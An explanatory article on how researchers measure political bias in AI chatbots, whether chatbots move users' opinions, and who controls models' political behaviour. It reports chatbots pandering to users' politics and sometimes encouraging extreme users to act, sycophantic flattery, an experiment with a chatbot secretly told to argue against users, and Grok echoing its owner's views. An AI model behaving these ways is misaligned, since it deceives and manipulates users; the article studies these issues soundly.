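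Human readers can notice tone and framing that a questionnaire misses. But they may not notice that an answer omits a fact they never knew, and they may mistake an accurate answer for a partisan one. Hall accepts this and says that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceived slant. The study also measures distance from American opinion in 2025, so the same answers might look conservative to readers in another country.

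### Paired prompts

Paired prompts can test for political bias without defining the political centre. For example, a tester asks a model for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws, then for one against them, and compares their quality. If the first essay is detailed and the second is short and full of warnings, the model has a double standard, whichever side is right about guns.

Anthropic used this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), with thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. Fortune (2025) reports that the share of even-handed results was 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports 95% for Claude.

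Anthropic designed this test and used Claude to grade it, which is a reason for caution, although two competitors scored higher than Claude. As a check, the company had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

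In *Clash of Languages*, an independent team (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the procedure to 11 models from early 2026. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs in 16 languages and marked 14.5% of them as uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. In uneven pairs, the supporting text was better 11.5 times as often as the opposing text.

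On those three subjects, the left in Western countries usually takes the supporting side. But "supporting" only means being for the topic as the researchers worded it. On crime, it means being for security measures. Part of the imbalance may therefore be a general tendency to argue better for things than against them, like the yes-saying in the Swedish study.

Paired-prompt tests don't measure which side a model favors when the prompt doesn't assign one. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still recommend the Democrat whenever a user asks which candidate is better. A model that refuses to write either essay can also pass.

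The grader can also skew the results. When Amayuelas and colleagues tried three graders from different companies, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. Khetan and Khetan (2026) found a similar problem in *PoliticsBench*, which used AI judges to score models in role-played political dilemmas on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of +15.5. Seven of the eight models scored between about +25 and +39, so the judges may account for a good part of their apparent lean.

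OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead varies the politics of the question. It describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic written from different political perspectives. One asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A good model should answer calmly whichever way the question is loaded. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5 mostly stayed neutral, and that its lapses included personal opinions and one-sided framing. Strongly liberal questions led to more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap was smaller than in earlier models.

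According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a critical news article, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its predecessors and that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of bias. The second figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because it is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. Outsiders can't check it, since only OpenAI has the conversations.

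### What a 30-word limit does to a score

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in The Washington Post in June 2026, tested models with the questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Gemini gave arguments from both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab markets as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

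The Post had told every model to write no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14-year-old, and not to give "the essay" a title. Thirty words is barely enough room for one argument. A critic reran the test with the same instructions on two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and got similar results, then removed the instructions one after another.

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
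|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, lifting the word limit accounts for 18 points of the fall and dropping the other instructions for another 28. The critic suspects the word "essay" is responsible for the second drop, because it may prompt a model to argue for one side. Changing the questions accounts for the last 18 points. One original question asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and the Post scored "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would reject it. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

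On the remaining questions, the critic also had newer AI models check the answers for any political preference, even when they covered both sides. They found at least a slight preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. So the Post's test greatly overstated how often these models leave out the other side, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left. The judging models came from the same two companies as the models they judged, although the critic checked samples by hand.

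Neither set of test conditions represents all the ways people use chatbots. Anthropic objected that the Post's test did not reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the results. Still, some people do ask chatbots for short answers, and the Post showed what they might get.

The wording of a request matters in other tests too. For each model, language and topic, Amayuelas and colleagues collected ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral. They then measured where the neutral texts fell between the other two groups. About 88% of the variation was between neutral texts with the same model, language and topic, where the main difference was the wording of the request. Language and topic explained most of the rest, and the choice of model explained less than 2% of the total.

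Results vary even more for Grok than for most models. American readers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning in 2025, while the Swedish researchers found Grok 4.3 the most conservative of their six models on migration, crime and gender. But The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones in the Post's test. Some of the variation comes from real changes between versions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

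### Where the lean comes from

The first possible cause is the text that models learn from. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that this data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. This would explain why models from rival companies resemble each other, and why Grok and Arya gave so many left-leaning answers against their owners' wishes. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. But the evidence is indirect, because the companies don't release their training data and outsiders can't trace an answer back to it.

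Post-training is a better-supported explanation. Faulborn and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found that the tuned models were generally further left. Mind Matters reports that the researcher David Rozado could move a model to a chosen political position with modest computing power and a small amount of tailored text. His experiment shows that post-training can create a slant, but not that it created the one in commercial models.

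Sakhawat and colleagues also blame post-training. They found that closed models scored 4.5 on SapplyValues' scale of cultural progressivism and open-weight models 2.6, and they think heavier safety training of closed models is a plausible reason. But they count ten nearly identical runs of each model as separate observations, which makes the gap look more certain than it is. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tested 43 older models and found that openness only weakly predicted a model's politics.

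Within post-training, the preferences of human raters are an obvious possible cause of a left lean. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers the raters would prefer, then use it to score the chatbot's answers. If the raters lean left, the chatbot may learn to as well. But Fulay and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained only to prefer truthful statements also developed a modest left lean, so raters' political preferences can't be the whole explanation.

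One possible explanation for that result is that the facts favour the left on some subjects. A model that reports the scientific consensus on climate change or vaccines will sound liberal in the United States. Economists' doubts about tariffs now sound liberal too, though many Republicans used to share them. That explanation can't account for a lean on questions of value, such as the death penalty.

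The critic of the Post's test proposes another mechanism. Developers work hard to stop their models from producing bigotry, and because bigoted text online often appears next to praise for mainstream right-wing politicians, a model may learn to avoid both. This idea and the common complaint that models absorb the liberal views of the engineers in San Francisco are both plausible, but nobody seems to have tested either directly.

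Some of the lean may come from measuring it against American politics. Developers sell the same models worldwide, and policies that divide Americans, such as public health insurance, have conservative supporters in many other countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar design, on American issues, found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Sweden, where the whole political spectrum is further left, they found no significant preference for any party.

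### Can a model be neutral?

Many scholars think complete neutrality is impossible. Any answer to a political question must leave out some facts, and people disagree about which facts matter. Giving both sides equal space does not solve this, because someone must first decide which questions have two sides. When the Post asked about conquering territory for resources, Gemini treated it as an open question and gave arguments for and against, while the other models treated it as closed and offered no argument for conquest. Refusing to answer would also have been a choice, and a neutral answer tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

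The different meanings of neutrality also conflict. A model can match the centre of public opinion, give each side the same quality of help, report the evidence accurately or keep quiet, but it often can't do all of these at once. If one party changes its mind about tariffs, a model that keeps giving the same accurate answer will move away from the political centre. Bruinsma and colleagues, citing Fisher and colleagues (2025), add that removing all political judgment from a model may not even be desirable. Budak similarly says that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and she worries more about answers that harm vulnerable groups.

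People who still want neutral models can accept most of this. A model that writes a good essay for one party and a poor one for the other is less fair than a model that writes two good ones, even if neither model is perfectly neutral. Researchers can use paired prompts to detect that difference without agreeing on where the political centre is. Hall also separates factual questions, which a model can answer directly, from questions that depend on values as well as facts, where it can set out the main arguments. Borderline cases remain hard because people disagree about whether some questions are factual.

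Another approach is to let people choose an AI's political outlook instead of building one neutral model for everyone. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would make the default version of ChatGPT as neutral as possible, but that the real solution was to let users adjust it, because "neutral" means different things to different people. Companies could also offer separate models with different political outlooks. Hall likes that no company would then dictate values to everyone, but he worries about people choosing an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

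More modestly, Budak asks companies to disclose the values they have built into their models, so that users know what they are using. Disclosure would let users allow for a model's slant, as readers do with a newspaper, though it would not make the model neutral. Hall advises companies to decide which values they will not compromise on and where they are willing to be neutral. For a closed model, that leaves the developer to decide which political questions are unsettled.

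## Do chatbots move their users' political opinions?

A chatbot's slant matters to politics mainly if it changes what people believe or how they vote. A chatbot may persuade its users toward one side, draw them toward the centre from both directions, or reinforce what each already thinks. People often confuse these three effects. The table shows how two imaginary users might move on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

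| | Left-wing user | Right-wing user | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot | −6 | +6 | 0 | 12 |
| Persuasion to the left | −8 | +4 | −2 | 12 |
| Convergence on the centre | −4 | +4 | 0 | 8 |
| Reinforcement | −8 | +8 | 0 | 16 |

A poll that tracks only average opinion would miss both convergence and reinforcement. Reinforcement can also make people more certain without changing their positions.

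### Williams's case that chatbots favour experts

Dan Williams published his technocratising thesis on 3 March 2026, in an essay called *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. It starts from a comparison with social media. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, had already argued that social media didn't so much manipulate the public as remove the gatekeepers who used to decide which opinions got a hearing. Popular views that elites had kept to the margins, including conservative and populist ones, became visible. Williams now thinks chatbots are moving influence back the other way, according to the passages quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

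One reason he gives is that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and a partisan or unreliable product would undermine that plan and expose them to lawsuits. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that a law firm won't pay for false summaries of case law, however entertaining they are. A company could in theory build a model that is accurate at work and flatters people's prejudices at home, but this is hard to do without damaging the model.

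The other reason is that chatbots can answer any odd question about vaccines, and then ten more, without getting tired or condescending. People who admit a mistake to a human expert may feel they have lost status, especially if others are watching. Admitting it to a chatbot in private carries little of that risk. Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" of experts that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago.

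According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it comes mostly from his own extensive use of chatbots. Some independent evidence supports it. Vox describes a study of 1.6 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a few. When the researchers used Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

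In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) predicts that AI will instead weaken experts' authority. One of his examples is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered doubters by citing his credentials. Page and Williams could both be right, because a patient can use a chatbot to find out what most specialists think and then use that to challenge their own specialist.

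### Is favouring experts a political bias?

People who welcome the effect hope it will restore a shared set of facts. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides media into "diverging" kinds, such as the printing press and social media, and "converging" kinds, such as American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three similar newscasts. Matthews thinks chatbots are converging too, because they give roughly the same answer to everyone who asks the same question without much context. After an immigration agent killed Renée Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that she had tried to run people over, but Grok, his company's chatbot, told users she had not.

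But experts and populists are opponents in many democracies, so a technology that favours experts also favours one political side. Williams himself supports this objection when he says that the views social media helped to spread often conflict with the "technocratic progressivism" of the liberal establishment. A populist voter could accept his whole argument and conclude that chatbots are biased.

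Many political questions depend on values as well as facts, even if, as a defender might reply, correcting a false belief about vaccines isn't partisan. Economists can estimate how immigration affects wages, but they have no special authority on how many immigrants a country should admit. If a chatbot presents the typical economist's preference as the expert view, it gives that preference more authority than it deserves.

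A shared picture of the world can also be wrong. Matthews recalls that in 1961 CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who challenged racial segregation on buses. A few years later, the same opinions were acceptable on television. Williams warns that experts are often wrong and that a narrower range of opinion could be harmful.

Other critics worry more about ownership. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* agrees that chatbots pull people toward mainstream liberal opinion. It attributes this to training text that overrepresents newspapers and academic publishers, but calls who will control this pull "the open question". Roper answers that the public has exchanged newspaper owners for AI company owners, who have even less interest in challenging the powerful.

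### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch, a journalist at the Financial Times, tried to measure the effect in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026), using tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the source as the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans.

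Burn-Murdoch found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but hardline conservatives toward the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided conversations toward the centre-left by a similar amount. So besides moderating extreme views, the chatbots also nudged most users to the left or right, depending on whose chatbot they used.

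No real users took part. According to a critical article by the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, giving half of them beliefs based on the survey data, and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

opinion after = 0.8 × opinion before + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

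If a chatbot's answer is at −2, slightly left of centre, the right-wing user in the table moves from +6 to +4.4 and the left-wing user from −6 to −5.2. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 12 to 9.6, and their average moves slightly left. The formula narrows the gap this way whenever a chatbot gives everyone the same answer. The simulation can therefore show where the chatbots' answers fall and how much they vary between users, but not whether anyone would be persuaded.

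Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, but the chatbots in that study had instructions to persuade people, and its results don't support a universal 20% shift. This is a strong objection to the size of the effect but a weaker one to its direction, because any positive weight would move users toward the chatbot's answer, unless real people react against what they read.

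He also objects that nobody has shown that a conversation between two language models predicts how a person will respond, particularly since models tend to be agreeable. Finally, he objects that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. This isn't quite fair, since Burn-Murdoch says his result holds after accounting for sycophancy, even when the chatbots know a user's political leanings.

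### Chatbots that agree with the user

*AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint from the same month, also used language models to simulate users. The simulated users had various political outlooks but never stated their ideology, and they talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user. They pandered most to users with extreme views, and sometimes encouraged them to act on those views.

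*AI Pandering* measured how far the chatbot moved toward the user, while Burn-Murdoch's analysis in the Financial Times compared the chatbot's answer with the user's opinion, so their results can both be true. Suppose the chatbot that starts at −2 shifts to 0 for the right-wing user and to −4 for the left-wing user. It has pandered to both, but each answer is still closer to the centre than the user is. By Burn-Murdoch's formula, the users end up at +4.8 and −5.6. The gap between them shrinks to 10.4, compared with 9.6 if the chatbot hadn't pandered, so they still converge, but less.

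The formula also leaves out the possibility that people become more confident when a chatbot agrees with them completely. It predicts no change in that case. The form of the conversation could matter too. Matthews expects convergence mainly when people ask a question without much context, whereas *AI Pandering* let the chatbots infer each user's politics over several turns. And if chatbots pander most to people with extreme views, their moderating effect is weakest on the people Burn-Murdoch expected them to moderate.

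Other research suggests that chatbots adapt to their users' politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it about unrelated subjects. ChatGPT tailored its answers to the politics it inferred. Companies may have a reason to allow this, because *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer them. Williams's commercial argument assumes that customers pay for accuracy, but some may prefer agreement.

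Most of this evidence concerns what chatbots write. It doesn't show that their agreement hardens people's opinions.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Experiments with people show that chatbots can be very persuasive when instructed to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

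| Persuader | Movement toward the proposal (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

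The models' main advantage was the amount they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. This casts doubt on the hope that chatbots will spread expert knowledge, because making many claims can persuade people even when the claims are wrong.

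Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) comes closer to testing Williams's mechanism. In this experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT after stating a view that differed from the consensus among academic economists. ChatGPT was instructed to argue truthfully for the consensus, and it persuaded people in both parties. It was less persuasive when people had first read a warning that its training data favoured the other party's sources. A politician who tells supporters that chatbots are rigged could therefore weaken any technocratising effect, whether or not the charge is true.

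*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots deliberately given a political bias changed people's policy opinions and how they divided up a budget, sometimes against their own party's position. Recognising the bias did little to reduce its effect. The ChatGPT experiment may have had a different result because its participants read a warning before the conversation began.

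*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) is one of the few experiments to include a chatbot that always agreed with the user. It had 83 participants. Among those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one. The groups are too small for precise estimates. These figures also leave out anyone who kept the same opinion and became more certain of it.

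### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the political conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose the subject. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

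For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on votes in an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The secret arguments would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The first estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The 21 points measure a change in the share of people supporting a policy, while the 13 points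 in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments measure strength of agreement, so the two aren't comparable.

One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers chose it partly because it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw an argument about it.

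The arguments that did appear were also weak. A typical conversation devoted 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. For people who received at least one argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as users who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

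The group whose chatbot had the secret instructions found it slightly more biased than the second group found theirs, and was slightly less willing to recommend it. To get a larger effect, a company would have to make the chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the manipulation easier to notice. Outsiders could also detect it by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers.

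The experiment tested whether a chatbot can change people's opinions, not which way a real company's chatbot would move them. The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so it pushed the two sides toward each other. The experiment also covered only one issue and used a deliberately restrained chatbot. A company could use post-training to make its model more persuasive, which the researchers did not try, and could keep trying to persuade users for years. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

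The results also limit Williams's thesis, since chatbots can't bring people closer to expert opinion on subjects people never discuss with them. In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. These shares could grow as people use chatbots for more of their news. AI may also influence people's politics through what others post. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that language models consistently changed the direction of social media posts on disputed topics, even when explicitly instructed to keep the meaning.

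The power that persuasive AI gives its makers depends partly on who else can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap access could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies that build them could still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

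## Who decides what an AI model says about politics?

A company can change its model's politics through the standing instructions or the post-training. Governments can act less directly, by refusing to buy a model whose answers they dislike or by forbidding companies to offer it to the public. Outsiders can read instructions that a company publishes, but they have to test the model's answers to detect a change in post-training.

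### Musk's changes to Grok

Elon Musk's xAI changed Grok's politics several times in 2025, often in public. In May, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification", according to *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, an NBC News story. The company promised to publish Grok's standing instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so users could see each change.

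In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 6 July, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Business Today (2025) noted that xAI might also have made changes it did not publish.

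The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok before and after these updates. By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Asked about political violence, Grok now answered that the left had been associated with more incidents since 2016. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because chatbots vary from one answer to the next. But The Decoder attributes most of them to short instructions such as "be politically incorrect", which are quick to write. They gave Musk an easy way to change Grok's answers but little control over how the answers changed.

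Grok also posted antisemitic messages on X that week, and xAI removed the part of Grok 3's instructions that allowed it to be politically incorrect. The instructions for its successor, Grok 4, contained a similar permission.

Grok 4 also showed how little a model's published instructions can reveal about its behaviour. The Decoder reports that it looked up Musk's views before answering contentious questions, although its instructions on GitHub didn't mention him and called for sources representing all parties. Users discovered this by watching what the model searched for. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the model had enough information to connect itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk. xAI then said it had stopped the behaviour.

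Later changes moved Grok's answers back toward neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*. By 2026, tests of Grok 4.3 gave conflicting results about which way it leaned.

Musk's view is that Grok had picked up a left-wing slant from its sources and that he was removing it. Most published tests support the first claim. But moving a model toward the middle requires someone to decide where the middle is, and at xAI that person was Musk. Because xAI published the instructions, outsiders could more easily connect the July changes to a choice the company had made.

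### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI publish longer documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 2024, and the company has revised it several times. Both companies use these documents in post-training, so the rules are meant to affect the model itself as well as the instructions it receives.

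The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words rather than loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on subjects such as abortion. If a user asks for its view, Claude can decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be able to argue for a position in terms that people who hold it would recognise.

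The Model Spec puts more weight on what might happen to the user. The model must not steer people toward its own agenda, including by leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial subjects. By default, it should take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions fairly.

A model that followed either document would probably give much the same answer to a question about gun laws. The documents differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic asks for professional restraint, while OpenAI warns that silence can also influence people. Anthropic guards against the same danger by telling Claude not to create a false balance where the evidence is clear. Neither document lists the questions on which the evidence is clear, so a great deal depends on examples and grading that the public doesn't see.

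Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers change the defaults. A business that builds on Claude can alter its even-handed behaviour within limits, so a debate-training app can ask for one-sided speeches. OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' requests.

Testers can hold a company to its written rules. If Claude lectures users about abortion, a tester can point to the rule it has broken. But the rules don't show how well the training worked, and the company can rewrite them at any time. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

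### The US order on "woke AI"

The American government has tried to influence models as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) prints in full. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory.
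- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives examples of what it is meant to prevent, such as a major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. People of any politics could call those pictures inaccurate. But the order's definition of DEI goes beyond factual errors to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both, and a truthful answer about their research would have to explain them. An agency that read the definition broadly could therefore make the second principle conflict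 with the first.

The compliance rules are milder than the order's language. A company can satisfy the second principle by disclosing its model's instructions, specifications or test results, so in theory it could sell the government a politically slanted model if it was open about the slant. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the company must pay for removing the model.

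The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every seller for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and risks, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, the results of tests with paired political prompts, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. They do not have to apply the rules to national security systems or to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

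Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance mainly as a set of disclosure duties. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too lightly. The guidance's effect on models' answers is hard to see so far. Most tests from the first half of 2026 still put the leading models somewhat left of centre, but they used the public versions, and a company can supply the government with a different one.

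### China's content rules

China regulates what AI models say to the public, regardless of who pays for the service. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services open to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of twelve includes patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. The measures prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

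A technical standard from 2024 turned these requirements into tests. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of those on a second list. The second list has to cover China's political system, history and heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

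American agencies can accept a slanted model if its maker discloses the slant, but a Chinese company's service must give acceptable answers or stay off the market. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that Chinese companies and the state don't always want the same things, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge.

The party's control weakens once a company publishes its model's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions the original avoided. The rules also don't apply to services that a company offers only abroad.

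### Comparing models from different countries

If governments and owners shape what models say, models from different countries should differ in their politics. To test this, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked each model to describe about 4,000 political figures, without mentioning ideology. They then gave the model each of its own descriptions and asked how positively the description portrayed the person. This showed which kinds of politician each model treated favourably. Asking for a description resembles ordinary use more closely than a political quiz does, since people often ask chatbots who somebody was.

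Models from different regions made different moral judgments about the same people. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models split into those aimed at international users and those aimed at users in China. But a single model also gave different assessments when asked in different languages.

The differences between languages weaken the claim in the paper's title. A model has the same creators in English and Chinese, so their ideology can't explain why its answers change. The more likely cause is that the model learned from different writing in each language. Regional differences could arise in the same way, because Chinese developers probably train on more Chinese text. The split among the Chinese models is better evidence that companies or regulators make a difference, since those models come from the same country. But the companies may just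 be giving different customers what they expect. Buyl and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in the title, writing only that a model's stance "appears to reflect" its creators' worldview.

### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The longest public fight over who controls a model's behaviour has been about how the model may be used, not about its political opinions. US intelligence and defence agencies had worked with Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out, among other uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

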